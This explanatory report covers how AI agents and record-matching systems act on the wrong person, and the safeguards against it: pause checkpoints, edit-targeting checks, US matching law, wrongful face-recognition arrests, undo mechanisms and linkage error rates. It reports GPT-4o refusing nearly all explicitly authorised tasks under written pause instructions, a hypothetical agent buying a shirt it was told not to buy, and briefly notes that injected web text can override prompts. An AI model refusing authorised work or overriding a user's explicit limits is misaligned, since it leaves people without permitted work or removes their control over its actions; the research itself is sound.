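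They want developers to treat a pause as competent work, provided it has a specific reason and leads to a next step. An agent might pause because required information is missing, because it can't confirm something the action depends on, or because nobody has approved this particular commitment. Depending on the reason, it asks for the missing detail, runs one limited check, or hands the task to a person with an account of what it tried. It keeps a record of the pause so a reviewer can tell a deliberate stop from a crash.

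Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian propose that software outside the model enforce these pauses, partly because malicious text on a web page can override an instruction in the prompt. They tested seven models in 144 simulated scenarios from personnel work and server administration. Going ahead would have been hazardous in 120 of them. In the other 24, the user had given the agent everything it needed, including explicit authorisation. They ran each model first without a pause policy, then with written instructions to pause, and then with a checkpoint that intercepted its tool calls.

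| Model and method | Hazards blocked | Authorised tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, no policy | 53.3% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4o, instructions | 83.3% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, checkpoint | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no policy | 61.7% | 29.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, instructions | 75.8% | 8.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, checkpoint | 90.0% | 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no policy | 80.0% | 45.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, instructions | 81.7% | 62.5% |
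| Gemini 2.5 Pro, checkpoint | 90.8% | 91.7% |

With written instructions alone, GPT-4o refused nearly everything, including tasks the user had explicitly authorised, while Gemini 2.5 Pro became more useful. An organisation could not have predicted this difference without running the test. With the checkpoint, all seven models blocked between 87.5% and 91% of the hazards and completed between 75% and 92% of the authorised tasks. The completion rates are based on only 24 scenarios, so one scenario changes a model's score by about four percentage points.

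These results look much better than the entity-binding gate's, but the checkpoint's task was easier. Its test for missing information only checks that every required field is filled, so the wrong Sarah's employee number passes, as it does in the payroll system's own checks. When the checkpoint asks for approval, the approver might catch the mistake if the request identifies the particular employee, and Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian do recommend that the request state the action's key details. Otherwise, catching a wrong Sarah requires something like the comparison of candidates in Suresh Babu and Indukuri's gate.

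### Checking commands and edits

In programming, software can sometimes verify a target outright. In *Look Before You Leap*, Althoubi (2026) studied automatic checks on the commands and file edits an agent is about to make. The checks use no AI model, so they need little computing power and always give the same answer for the same input.

For commands, the checker confirms that the command is well formed, that the program it names exists on the computer, and that the program accepts the options given. In a test of 9,930 commands for 482 programs, it caught 95.8% of the invalid ones and wrongly flagged 10.0% of the valid ones, typically in under three milliseconds. Every false alarm came from the options check, because the checker's list of valid options had gaps, but the other two checks by themselves caught only half of the errors. When Althoubi let the checker abstain on the most ambiguous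 kind of option, the false alarm rate fell to 7.0% and it caught just as many errors.

An agent's accuracy in editing files depends heavily on how it identifies the place to edit. It can use a line number, the name of a function (a named block of code), or a quotation of the text to replace. Althoubi prepared 640 edits to 224 files and determined the correct result of each in advance, so that a misplaced edit would be obvious. When the file had shifted by one line, edits by line number corrupted 99.1% of files without an error message. Edits by function name hit the wrong function 12.7% of the time even in unchanged files, because some files contained two functions with the same name, just as two employees of a company may share a name.

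Edits that quoted the existing text were never made in the wrong place when the software required a single match, exact except for spacing. Without such a match, the edit failed visibly and the agent could try again.

Exact quotation fails if someone has changed the text even slightly, so Althoubi also built a tool that accepts near matches. It uses much the same rule as the gate for emails, requiring a similarity of at least 0.90 and a lead of at least 0.20 over the runner-up. It made one silent error in 8,320 trials. But on single edits to files that had changed, it completed only 51%, while a more permissive matcher completed 98% and misplaced about 2%. The strict rule therefore blocked roughly 20 good edits for each bad one, which is a poor tradeoff if a later test would catch the bad edit anyway. The strict rule is much easier to defend for edits with several parts, where the permissive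 matcher went wrong 39% of the time.

Quoting the target could also protect a payment. If the agent sent the payroll system "40471, Sarah Lewis, Bristol" instead of the number alone, the system could refuse the payment whenever the number and the description didn't match. This would catch an agent that had swapped two digits and written 40417, the number of the Sarah Lewis in Leeds. It would catch an agent that had chosen the wrong Sarah only if the description came from the manager's request, because a description copied from the wrong record would match that record's number. *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar principle against attackers. An invoice may supply the amount of a payment, but the authority to pay the recipient must come from the user or whoever set up the agent.

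### Errors in the trusted record

All of these checks depend on a record or reference list, and they can do little if it is wrong. Suppose a company has only one Sarah Lewis, and a clerk typed another employee's bank details into her file. The name and department fit, and no other candidate is a close match, so the gate clears the payment and the money goes to the wrong person. Raising the minimum score would not help, because her score is already near the maximum.

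The minimum lead can fail in the same way. If a health service has given twins a single number and merged their files, a search finds one record instead of two, so there is no runner-up to trigger a question.

The trial of the entity-binding gate could not measure this weakness, because its scoring treated the simulated records as correct. Suresh Babu and Indukuri acknowledge that real company systems contain stale and incomplete records. Althoubi likewise states that the checks on commands and edits establish whether the software can carry out an action as written, not whether the user wanted that action. *AgentAbstain* included contradictory records, but an agent can notice a contradiction only if it consults a second source, and a gate that draws all its candidates from one file has no second source.

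## The case for independent evidence and notice before acting on a match

If a clerk has typed another employee's bank details into Sarah Lewis's file, no check that reads only the file can find the mistake. Sarah would spot it in seconds because she knows her own account number. A stricter approach than human approval or automatic checking therefore treats a match as a lead to investigate, never as sufficient grounds for action. It requires independent evidence that the match is to the right person before anyone stops her benefits or arrests her. Wherever possible, she should also be told about the match and have time to dispute it.

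The rule applies however high the match scores, because twins and close lookalikes can score as high as a true match. Checking the same evidence again doesn't help much. In 2020, an investigator at the American bank SunTrust told police that face recognition software had suggested a woman as the suspect in a fraud. According to the investigator's memo, which the civil liberties group ACLU (2026) quotes in a letter about the case, a comparison of her arrest photographs with stills from the bank's cameras then "resulted in the identification". The software had picked her because she looked like the person in the stills, so anyone who compared the pictures again would probably see the resemblance too, whether or not the match was right.

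The matched person often has better evidence. She knows where she was on the day of a crime, whether she has a twin, and whether she ever used the bank account under her name. Her answer is also only a lead, because a guilty person can lie, but somebody can check it against employer or bank records.

### The 1988 Act on computer matching

In 1977, the US welfare department compared the federal payroll with records of families on welfare to find government employees receiving improper payments. *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act* (Ortiz, 2022), a Congressional Research Service report, describes this exercise, Project Match, as one of the first well-known cases of a federal agency matching data. In 1986, the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, concluded that agencies' use of computers had eroded the protections of the Privacy Act of 1974, the main law on federal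 records about people. Congressional committees worried that people could suffer from inaccurate information without a fair chance to respond. The committees also couldn't find out how many matches agencies were running.

Congress responded with the *Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988*. It applies only to "matching programs", which are computerised comparisons of records, mainly to check whether people qualify for federal benefits or to recover overpayments and debts. Such a comparison must involve at least two automated federal record systems, or a federal system and the records of a state or local government. The Act also covers computerised comparisons of federal personnel or payroll records. The definition doesn't mention accuracy, so the same duties apply however accurate the match is.

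When a match suggests that someone isn't entitled to a benefit, an officer or employee must independently verify the information before the agency suspends, reduces, ends or finally denies the benefit, or takes other adverse action. Under the Act, this requires "independent investigation and confirmation" of the information the agency intends to rely on. Where relevant, the official must confirm the amount of any asset or income involved, whether the person actually had access to it for their own use, and when they had it.

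These questions deal with different ways a match can mislead. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, matches its needs-based benefits against tax records. Suppose the comparison shows $900 of bank interest under a veteran's name and Social Security number. The true figure might be $90. The veteran might be a joint holder who uses the account only to pay his mother's bills, or he might have closed the account before he applied for the benefit. Or the interest might belong to a stranger whose number someone mistyped. The Act doesn't list identity among the facts to confirm, but an official who asks whether this veteran ever had access to the money should also discover that it belongs to someone else. The Act gives this job to an officer or employee, so an agency that followed its wording could not leave it to an AI agent.

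The agency must also send the veteran a notice that states its findings and tells him he can contest them. Under the 1988 text, it must then wait 30 days, or until the benefit programme's own notice period ends if that is later. His payments continue in the meantime, so he can correct a mistake before he loses any income. To pressure agencies into following these steps, the Act forbids other agencies to supply them with records for matching if there is reason to believe they are not complying.

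An agency may act before the notice period ends if it determines that waiting could endanger public health or safety. This exception, as Congress worded it in 1988, removes the duty to notify and wait but not the duty to verify.

Congress excluded many other matches. The 1988 Act doesn't cover matches for statistics, research, most tax administration, or security clearance checks, or those by a criminal law enforcement agency gathering evidence against a person it has already named. In 2016, Congress also exempted matches by inspectors general, the officials who investigate fraud and waste in federal agencies. The Office of Management and Budget, which issues guidance on the Act, reads it as letting an agency match its own records and act on the results without following these steps, as long as the people affected aren't federal personnel.

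Another exception can remove the check on identity. According to a policy manual of the Social Security Administration (1997), the agency's Data Integrity Board, a group of senior officials that oversees its matching, can waive independent verification under certain conditions if the data consist only of identification and the amount of benefits paid. A false match is a mistake about identification, so the waiver covers the information that would be wrong, even though such data may well be reliable in general.

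The Act's protections are also limited to US citizens and permanent residents, because the *Privacy Act of 1974*, which it amended, defines "individual" that way. A foreign student or temporary worker therefore has no rights under the Act. It also places no duties on private companies, so an employer whose agent paid the wrong Sarah would not have broken it.

It is hard to tell how many errors the duty to verify has prevented. Ortiz reports that no central list of active matching programmes exists and that a 1995 law ended the regular reports to Congress on them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that agencies disagreed about which matches the Act covers. The Act shows that a government can write this view into law and still run programmes that match millions of records. It provides little evidence about how well verification works.

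### The arrest of Alain Vizcay Osorio

The 1988 Act does not cover a police search for an unknown suspect because the search does not involve benefits or payroll. The main American protection against a false match in such a search is the Fourth Amendment, which requires police to have probable cause for an arrest, roughly a reasonable basis for believing that the person committed a crime.

On 30 August 2024, a man tried to cash a fake cheque at a bank in Florence, Kentucky, using what appeared to be a fake Texas driving licence. The teller refused, and the man left. Ryan Kilmer, a Florence detective, ran a still from the bank's security camera through face recognition software. *Federal Judge Rules Detective Can Be Sued for Jailing Man* (Uniting Now, 2026), a newsletter account of the case, reports that the software returned two candidates. One was Alain Vizcay Osorio, a Nebraska resident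 whose old booking photograph was on file, and the other was a man with a Facebook profile.

Kilmer settled on Osorio for reasons that Osorio's later lawsuit doesn't explain. According to the suit, Osorio and the suspect had little in common beyond being Black men with facial hair. In his arrest warrant application, Kilmer wrote that he had used "investigatory tools" to identify the suspect, but he did not mention face recognition.

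Police arrested Osorio in Florida on 9 January 2025 and sent him to Kentucky, where he faced felony forgery charges. He spent more than two weeks in jail before his release on bond on 24 January. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 7 May, after he proved he had been at work in Nebraska at the time of the crime. These dates come from Uniting Now. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, gives 2024 as the year of the arrest, perhaps because the attempted fraud happened that year.

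According to Osorio's complaint, Florence police policy already treated a face match only as a lead and did not allow it to establish a suspect's identity by itself. Osorio's alibi was also available from the day of the crime. Apparently nobody called his employer before the arrest, though a call might have cleared him.

Osorio sued Kilmer in January 2026 for false arrest and malicious prosecution. In November 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith refused to dismiss the suit. ID Tech quotes his ruling that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" that someone has committed a crime. Meredith saw good reason to believe that Kilmer would not have obtained the warrant if he had fully explained how he identified Osorio. At this stage, he also denied Kilmer qualified immunity, which shields officials from lawsuits unless they violated clearly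 established law.

As of mid-November 2026, the case had not gone to trial. A judge ruling on a motion to dismiss asks only whether the alleged facts, if true, would amount to a violation, so Meredith has not decided whether Kilmer relied on the match alone. Kilmer denies wrongdoing. Other courts don't have to follow the ruling, and it concerns arrests by the police, not payments or deletions by a company. But Meredith's wording covers any conclusion by AI, so it would also apply to an arrest after an agent had matched a name or a phone record.

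### Why a lead-only rule can fail

Kentucky police forces that want a rule like Florence's can copy a model policy from the Kentucky League of Cities (2025), which states that face recognition does not by itself establish probable cause to arrest someone or obtain a search warrant. In New Jersey, a legislative committee has advanced a bill to limit the use of face matches in arrest warrants.

Detroit accepted more detailed terms in 2024, when it settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom its police had wrongly arrested after a face match. Its officers may no longer arrest someone solely because of a face match, or solely because a witness picked the person out of a photo line-up that directly followed one. They need independent and reliable evidence linking the person to the crime before they hold such a line-up. The city also agreed to audit earlier cases in which officers used face recognition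 to obtain an arrest warrant.

Police can easily break rules like these if nobody outside the force can see how an officer identified the suspect. Kilmer's application did not mention the software, and a similar omission is at issue in a Cleveland murder case. *Ohio v. Tolbert* (2026), NACDL's summary of a brief by criminal defence lawyers supporting the accused, describes how a detective was warned that a face search result was only a lead. The detective then told a judge that police had "received an identification" from a fusion center, an office where agencies share intelligence. The application did not mention the software, which had returned photographs of several people.

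The trial judge in Cleveland suppressed the evidence that police found in the suspect's house, and prosecutors have appealed, according to the ACLU of Ohio, which supports the defence. Since the police did find evidence there, the match may well have been correct. Enforcing the rule through suppression can therefore mean discarding good evidence against a guilty person. Requiring officers to disclose the match and the other candidates when they apply for a warrant would do much less harm, and the judge could then ask what else they have. Fan (2025), a law review article on identifications from large databases, discusses notice and disclosure before trial so that defendants can challenge the match. That would help at trial, but by then the person may already have spent weeks in jail.

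### What counts as independent evidence

New evidence adds little if it would probably point to the same person even if the match were wrong. A second reviewer's comparison of the same two photographs therefore adds little. An employer's attendance record is more useful because an innocent lookalike has no particular reason to have been absent from work on the day of the crime.

Police arrested Robert Dillon, a Florida man, after a face match. In the ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), his lawyers allege that the detective knew of evidence suggesting Dillon was not the suspect and left it out of the warrant application. A search of number-plate reader records indicated that Dillon's vehicles had not been in the county around the time of the incident. The suspect was supposedly a "regular" at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, but Dillon lived hundreds of miles away in Fort Myers. He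 also denied the accusation and had distinctive features that the suspect lacked. None of these facts is conclusive, since he could have travelled in somebody else's car, but the plate records and where he lived do not depend on what his face looks like.

| Evidence after a face match | Would it probably point to an innocent lookalike too? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Another officer compares the same photographs | Yes | Repeats the original comparison |
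| A witness picks the matched person from a line-up | Quite possibly | The person was in the line-up because of the resemblance |
| Number-plate readers place the person's car nearby | No, unless the person lives nearby | Someone else may have been driving |
| The person's fingerprint is on the forged cheque | No | A fingerprint search can produce lookalikes of its own |
| An employer confirms the person was absent that day | No | Many other people were absent too |

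Eyewitness identification is the hardest case because it seems independent of the software match but can be shaped by it. Suppose a bank teller saw the fraudster. The software searches a huge file for someone who looks like him, and the police then show her that person among others who probably look less like him. She may honestly pick the lookalike. If an officer shows her only the matched photograph, she has even less to compare it with, and the photograph may replace her memory of the man she saw. Law Commentary's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest Linked to Facial Recognition Search* reports that Dillon's suit faults the police agencies for having no rules on line-ups that follow a software match.

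A witness can still supply independent evidence if she gives it before seeing any photograph. She might describe a scar or an accent, which the police could then check. Someone who has known the suspect for years is also better placed to identify him than a teller who saw him for two minutes.

Office records can also share a source. Suppose an agent finds Sarah Lewis's account number in the payroll file and confirms it in the finance system. If the finance system imports its account numbers from payroll every night, the second lookup only returns a copy of the payroll number, including any error. To get independent evidence, the agent or a colleague would have to ask Sarah, using contact details that did not come from the record being checked.

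Evidence can also be independent but too weak to justify an action. Living in the same city as the suspect is consistent with guilt, but it is also true of hundreds of thousands of other people. This fact could satisfy a rule that requires "some corroboration" without specifying how much. Detroit's rule is better because it requires evidence that links the person to the crime, and living in the same city does not do that.

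### When notice or delay causes harm

Telling a fraudster about a match can give him time to empty an account or destroy documents. Investigators therefore have good reason to keep some matches secret, which may be why Congress exempted inspectors general. But this objection applies only to notice, because an investigator can obtain independent evidence, such as an employer's records, without alerting the suspect, as Kilmer could have done. The danger is also limited for a regular benefit. A recipient who learns that his agency has found undeclared wages cannot easily change the employer's payroll, and the agency can try to recover what it pays him during the notice period.

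Notice works only if the person who receives it wants to correct the mistake. A veteran who is about to lose his benefit will object at once. But the wrong Sarah, told that she is about to receive a bonus, may assume she has earned it, and the Sarah who closed the sale gets no notice because the system hasn't matched her to the bonus. For payments, independent evidence has to come from someone other than the recipient, such as the manager who ordered the bonus. Notice can also fail when two people's records have been mixed up, because the letter may go to the other person's address and the agency may take silence for agreement.

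The full procedure would be excessive for small or reversible actions. An agent shouldn't have to investigate Alex's identity and wait 30 days before emailing about a launch. The 1988 Act requires verification and notice only before an adverse action against someone. A similar rule for agents could apply to reports to the police, account closures and other actions that would seriously harm the wrong person, with simpler checks for ordinary messages.

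Emergencies are harder to accommodate. Delaying a benefit cut protects the person at risk of a mistake, because she keeps receiving money, but a patient may die if a dispatcher delays an ambulance. The exception for public health and safety would not fully solve this problem even if it applied to emergency calls, because the 1988 text still requires somebody to verify the information first. A dispatcher can ask a caller to repeat the address, which takes seconds and provides evidence independent of the phone's coordinates. If the caller cannot speak, the coordinates may be the only evidence available, and a rule against acting on them alone would leave the caller without help.

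## The case for acting quickly and correcting mistakes afterwards

When someone calls 911 and cannot speak, the caller may die while the dispatcher waits for better evidence of the address. Nobody would count that death as a wrong-entity action, since no ambulance went to the wrong place. People who favour acting quickly argue that approval prompts, target checks and notice periods all cause similar uncounted harm through delay. They would let an agent act on its best guess, watch what happens and correct any mistakes.

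### What a minute is worth

In 2015, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American phone networks, ordered phone companies to locate 911 callers more precisely. The FCC estimated in the order, *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements*, that the faster emergency response could save about 10,120 lives a year. At $9.1 million per life, the Transportation Department's figure at the time, the benefit came to about $92 billion a year.

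The estimate relies on a study of 73,706 emergencies around Salt Lake City in 2001. The FCC explained in the Federal Register (2014) that the study found that when ambulances arrived a minute sooner, the share of patients who died within 90 days fell from 6% to 5%. This implied 746 fewer deaths a year in that area. Scaling up by population would give more than 70,000 fewer deaths a year nationwide, so the FCC presumably assumed that ambulances would reach only some callers a minute sooner.

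The study measured how quickly ambulances arrived, but the FCC had to assume how much time a better location would save. Its assumption of one minute may be too low for calls from large buildings. In a test that San Francisco fire officials reported to the FCC, shrinking the search area by 90% saved between 4 and 17 minutes. AT&T objected that a faster response wouldn't necessarily reduce deaths, even if delay increases them. The FCC replied that people in cardiac arrest can survive if treatment reaches them quickly, ideally within three to five minutes.

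In *Wireless E911 Location Accuracy Requirements* (2025), a notice proposing stricter rules, the FCC repeated its estimate of 10,120 lives saved but asked whether the predicted benefits had materialised. Ten years on, it offered no count of lives actually saved. It put the first-year cost of the new proposals at about $10.9 million, which saving two people would cover at $9.1 million per life. Better location data is therefore probably worth buying even if the original estimate is far too high. The size of the effect matters more to a dispatcher deciding whether to spend a minute on checks.

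Studies disagree on whether ambulance response times affect deaths. *Do Emergency Medical System Response Times Matter for Health Outcomes?* (Wilde, 2013) appears to be the published version of the Salt Lake City research. Medical studies had generally found no link between response times and deaths, but Wilde argues that they did not account for how severe the emergency was. If ambulances hurry most for the sickest patients, fast responses can look no safer than slow ones. Wilde therefore used the distance to the nearest ambulance headquarters, which affects speed but presumably not severity, and found that response time did affect deaths. HealthDay (2019) reported a similar association for car crashes across 2,268 US counties.

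On the other side, *Response time effectiveness*, an observational study of one city's ambulances, found that patients were more likely to survive when crews arrived within five minutes, but that the risk of death was roughly the same for all longer response times. *Rethinking Emergency Medical Services*, a white paper from NAEMT, an association of emergency medical technicians, says that response time makes little or no difference on most calls and that only 6.9% of patients need potentially lifesaving treatment.

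These findings are compatible if a minute matters a lot to a few patients and hardly at all to the rest. But the Salt Lake City result then looks high. If only 6.9% of patients can benefit, a fall in deaths from 6% to 5% means that one minute would decide whether about one in seven of them lives. State ambulance officials told the FCC that even in cardiac arrest, the chance of survival falls by only 7% to 10% for each minute without resuscitation. Still, a dispatcher with a silent caller can't tell whether the patient is one of the few for whom a minute matters.

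### When the odds justify acting

Suppose that acting on the right target gains B and acting on the wrong one loses L, both compared with doing nothing. If p is the chance that the target is right, acting does more good than harm on average when p × B is greater than (1 − p) × L, which rearranges to

p > L / (L + B).

A dispatcher might think an address is 60% likely to be right. The table shows whether that probability is enough to justify each of two actions, using made-up points for gains and losses.

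| Action | B (right address) | L (wrong address) | Threshold | Act at 60%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Send an ambulance | 100: may save a life | 5: disturbs a household and ties up a crew | 4.8% | Yes |
| Armed raid to arrest a suspect | 10: arrests the suspect sooner | 1,000: may kill or traumatise someone innocent | 99.0% | No |

Changing the points would move the thresholds, but with any reasonable choice the gap between them would remain. A system that labels an address "verified" without specifying the action therefore makes misuse more likely, because a location good enough for sending an ambulance may be far from adequate for a raid.

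The rule's result depends on what people believe is happening at the address. If police think someone inside is about to be killed, B might rise to 1,000, which lowers the threshold for the raid to 50%, and the doubtful address meets it. They should discount B by the chance that the report is false, or a single unverified call could send armed officers to the wrong address.

There is also usually an option besides acting at once and doing nothing. If a reliable check is available, checking first avoids L when the target is wrong but causes D, the harm from the delay, when the target is right. Acting at once is better only if p exceeds L / (L + D). Asking a caller to repeat the address takes about five seconds, which might lose 1 point of the 100. The threshold for sending the ambulance without asking rises to 5 / (5 + 1), or 83%, so at 60% the dispatcher should ask. If the caller can't speak,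 the dispatcher can't check, and the threshold drops back to 4.8%. In practice, a dispatcher can often send the ambulance and keep asking while it is on its way, which avoids most of the delay.

D is usually tiny for an ordinary payment, because Sarah loses almost nothing if her bonus arrives an hour later. The case for speed is therefore much weaker than in an emergency, even if the wait annoys the person who gave the order.

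An agent that applies the rule also needs a realistic estimate of p. A match score of 0.92 does not mean a 92% chance that the match is right, particularly after a search of a large file. The rule also adds up gains and losses that fall on different people. A household that armed officers raid by mistake does not benefit from faster arrests elsewhere.

### Undo and limits on damage

Some software engineers have designed agents around correcting mistakes. In *GoEX*, Patil, Zhang and colleagues (2024) describe a program that carries out an agent's actions and lets the user judge the results afterwards. They argue that results are often easier to judge than plans, though they accept that judging an audit report may require checking how it was produced.

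GoEX handles mistakes partly by undoing them. When the agent posts a message, for example, GoEX looks for a known action that would reverse it. If it has none, it prompts the model to propose one, and records whether the reversal worked so that it can reuse or avoid it next time. Patil and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a successful reversal, so developers can restrict the agent to actions whose reversals they have approved themselves. For databases, GoEX can also hold a change open until the user commits or cancels it, which is more reliable but slows the system down.

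When an action can't be undone, GoEX limits the damage by restricting what the agent can access. A user might accept the risk of a pizza going to the wrong address but not want the agent to have access to a bank account. If the request mentions only Slack, a messaging service, GoEX gives the agent only the Slack login.

These limits do little against wrong-entity actions, because the agent is using the right service. Patil and colleagues' main example is an assistant that sends a sensitive email to the wrong recipient. It needs permission to send email to do its job, and that permission covers everyone in the address book. To contain this kind of mistake, an owner also has to limit the targets, for instance by blocking attachments to people outside the company or capping payments to new recipients. *GoEX* also presents a design without testing how often users notice mistakes in time to reverse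 them.

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring things exactly as they were. Someone must have a full record of the earlier state. Whoever is undoing the action must already be able to restore that state without anyone else's help. And no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the change. A payment to the wrong Sarah fails the second condition once the money is in her account, because the company needs her or her bank to return it. A confidential email fails the third as soon as a stranger receives it.

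Waghmare and Sufi rated 536 tools available to agents. Of the 203 that do more than read information, they put 115 in the least reversible class. When Sufi reviewed 148 of these draft ratings with help from an AI system, only about half matched, and nearly all the other tools were rated harder to reverse. The figures count available tools, not how often agents use them, so they are compatible with Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of actual tool calls are irreversible.

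Saving copies first would have replaced few approvals in their data. They replayed 1,209 recorded runs of ordinary tasks under a policy that required the agent to ask before any action that was hard to reverse. The policy produced 1,904 requests, and letting the agent skip the request when it could save and restore a private file removed only one. This exemption applied only to additions to files, so an agent that mostly edits documents would benefit more.

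Undoing an action can also cause damage. If an agent edits the wrong file and a colleague then adds a page to it, restoring the earlier copy deletes the colleague's page. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, a tool that merged the versions kept the later work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, but left overlapping edits for a person to resolve.

### Holding periods and staged actions

When nobody can undo an action, delaying it gives people a chance to cancel it. A mail program can hold a message for 30 seconds, and a payroll system can hold bonuses until the evening. The delay also makes the right recipients wait, so it should be longest where waiting does little harm and a mistake would do a lot.

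*CoAgent (2026)*, a system for coordinating several agents, requires a developer to write each tool in three parts. To delete a database, the first part saves its contents, the second deletes it, and the third can restore it. Tools that send emails or payments have no third part, so the system holds those actions until agents earlier in the order have finalised their work. *MemTX (2026)* similarly blocks a refund until the agent has settled on the belief that justifies it, for example that the customer is eligible. These rules keep an agent from acting on a half-finished plan, but they add no evidence about identity, so an agent that has settled on the wrong customer will still pay the refund.

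A hold helps only if someone who could recognise the mistake looks at the action before it takes effect. For example, the manager might get a list each evening of the day's bonuses, with names, branches and employee numbers. If nobody reads the list, the hold only delays the payment to the wrong Sarah by a few hours.

An agent can also begin with a step that is easier to reverse. It can freeze an account before closing it, archive a file before deleting it, or share a link that the sender can withdraw instead of attaching the document. Police can drive to a doubtful address and watch it before anyone breaks down the door. Starting this way keeps much of the benefit of speed and reduces the risk, although freezing the wrong person's account can still leave them unable to pay the rent.

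Few agents seem to have a way to undo their actions yet. *Always-On Agents (2026)*, a survey of research on agents with lasting memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any way to roll back what an agent had done.

### Finding out what the agent did

To repair a mistake, an agent has to know what it has done, and it can't reliably learn that from an error message. A bank can process a payment even though its reply to the agent gets lost. If the agent assumes the payment failed, it will pay again. The same can happen during a repair, so a company that tries to take back a mistaken bonus might deduct it twice.

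Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested a remedy in a simulated office. After an unclear response, their software checked whether the action had taken effect, and let the agent retry only if it had not. Each request also carried a label so that the receiving system could recognise and ignore repeats. They compared this with an agent told to retry without checking.

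In one task, an agent had to activate a customer's account and send a single welcome message. When faults were frequent, the agent that retried blindly succeeded in 64% of runs and caused duplicate effects in 72%, compared with 100% and 20% for the agent that checked. In a separate test, an agent that checked but never retried did about as well as one that did both, so most of the gain seems to come from checking. The trial covered only two tasks, with 25 runs for each combination of task, method and fault level, and an agent told to retry blindly is a weak baseline. A duplicate rate of 20% is still far too high for payments.

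The check can confirm only that the agent did what it set out to do. If the agent paid a £500 bonus to the wrong Sarah, the check would pass because the money was in the account the agent had chosen.

### Who notices the mistake, and who pays for it

Acting can produce evidence that no earlier check could have found. An ambulance crew that reaches an empty house knows within minutes that something is wrong, and a misdirected email may bring a reply from the stranger who received it. This evidence is independent of the record that produced the match, which is an advantage over asking the agent to check its own work.

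Other mistakes stay hidden, such as a misdirected bonus that neither Sarah is likely to report. Patil and colleagues warn that when feedback arrives late, further changes may build on the first one. By the time the manager notices, the bonus may have affected Sarah's tax, her pension contributions and next year's budget. Somebody then has to correct each of these separately.

While a mistake is being corrected, the person affected bears the loss. Kentucky prosecutors dropped the charges against Alain Vizcay Osorio, so in a sense the authorities corrected their mistake, but he had already spent more than two weeks in jail. Compensation can cover lost wages and bank charges, but it can't restore those weeks, make a stranger forget someone's medical report or bring back a patient who died after waiting too long.

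Later correction also depends on records that show where things went wrong. In the *Fortune* article *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money*, Luitel (2026) imagines a user who tells an agent to find a shirt for under $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys one anyway. The shop has a record of the order, the agent's provider has the instruction, and the payment service has the charge. Each record may be accurate, but none links the charge to the instruction that forbade it.

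Luitel proposes that the provider sign a record linking the user's account and the particular agent to the task and its limits. Every company's records would include the task's reference number, the shop would check the limits before accepting the order, and later tampering would be detectable. Google's Agent Payments Protocol already provides some of this. The AI AGENT Act, a US Senate bill introduced in July 2026, would generally require agents acting for users to keep records in real time, but it would not expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

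Even a complete chain of this kind could miss a wrong-entity action. If the instruction was "give Sarah in sales £500" and the agent paid the wrong Sarah in sales, the payment would still appear to satisfy every limit. The record would expose the error only if it also included the other candidates and the reason the agent rejected them. *Always-On Agents* adds that each outside effect should link back to the records that justified it. A company that discovers wrong bank details in a file could then find every payment that relied on them.

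How careful a company will be depends partly on who bears the loss from a mistake, which Google's protocol does not settle. Suppose a company gains 10 points by acting quickly on a correct match, while a stranger loses 100 if the match is false. Counting both, the company should act only if it is at least 91% sure the match is correct. If it bears only 10 of those 100 points, its own threshold falls to 50%, and it can profit from acting on matches that are wrong almost half the time. Making it liable for the whole loss would restore the threshold to 91% if the stranger finds out about the mistake and can prove who made it.

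## How often records about people are matched wrongly

A company that wants to act only when it is at least 91% sure of a match needs to know how often its matches are wrong. Much of the evidence comes from researchers who link hospital, welfare and care-home records to study whole populations. Their links seldom lead to action against anyone, but the task is the same as working out which of several people named Sarah Lewis to pay.

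Bhatt, Jagodzinski and colleagues (2018), in *Linkage Quality Assessment for Anonymously linked Administrative Data*, tested software that links people's records across government programmes using anonymised personal details. They asked twenty organisations that had supplied the data to look up random samples of 50 people in their own original files. The samples included people the software had linked to another programme and people it had not. Across 2,000 people, the software made false matches about 3% of the time and missed virtually no true matches.

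If 3% of links are false, an agency that stopped 10,000 people's benefits because of such links would be wrong about 300 of them. Bhatt and colleagues saw no need to adjust their data because the links were for research. However, 11 of the 13 publications reviewed in *The Impact of Data Linkage Errors on Health and Social Research* (Monchka, Bodawatte Gedara and colleagues, 2026) reported that linkage errors had considerably affected research findings, though researchers who find no effect may be less likely to publish.

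The 3% is also a rough figure because the samples were small, as Bhatt and colleagues warn. If 3% of links are false, a random sample of 50 links has a 22% chance of containing no false matches. An organisation that checked only its own 50 links could easily conclude that its matching was perfect.

### Why a rate from a small file does not carry over

An Australian study, *Event-based record linkage in health and aged care services data*, estimated how the rate of false matches rises with population size. It linked hospital stays to stays in residential aged care by comparing dates, such as the date a patient left hospital and the date a resident entered a care home. Under the same matching rules, the estimated maximum false-match rate was 1.68% for a population of 10,000 people of one sex and 5.87% for 35,000.

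The population grew 3.5 times and so did the error rate. Suppose two files describe the same N people. They contain N correct pairs of records and N × (N − 1) wrong ones. If the software finds every correct pair and accepts a fraction f of the wrong ones, then

false matches per true match = (N − 1) × f.

Doubling the number of people doubles the correct pairs but roughly quadruples the wrong ones. The Australian estimates fit this formula with an f of about 1.7 in a million, if their rates mean false matches per true match. The table extends the calculation to larger files.

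| People in each file | False matches per 100 true ones | Share of declared matches that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.7 | 98% |
| 35,000 | 5.9 | 94% |
| 1 million | 168 | 37% |
| 10 million | 1,680 | 6% |

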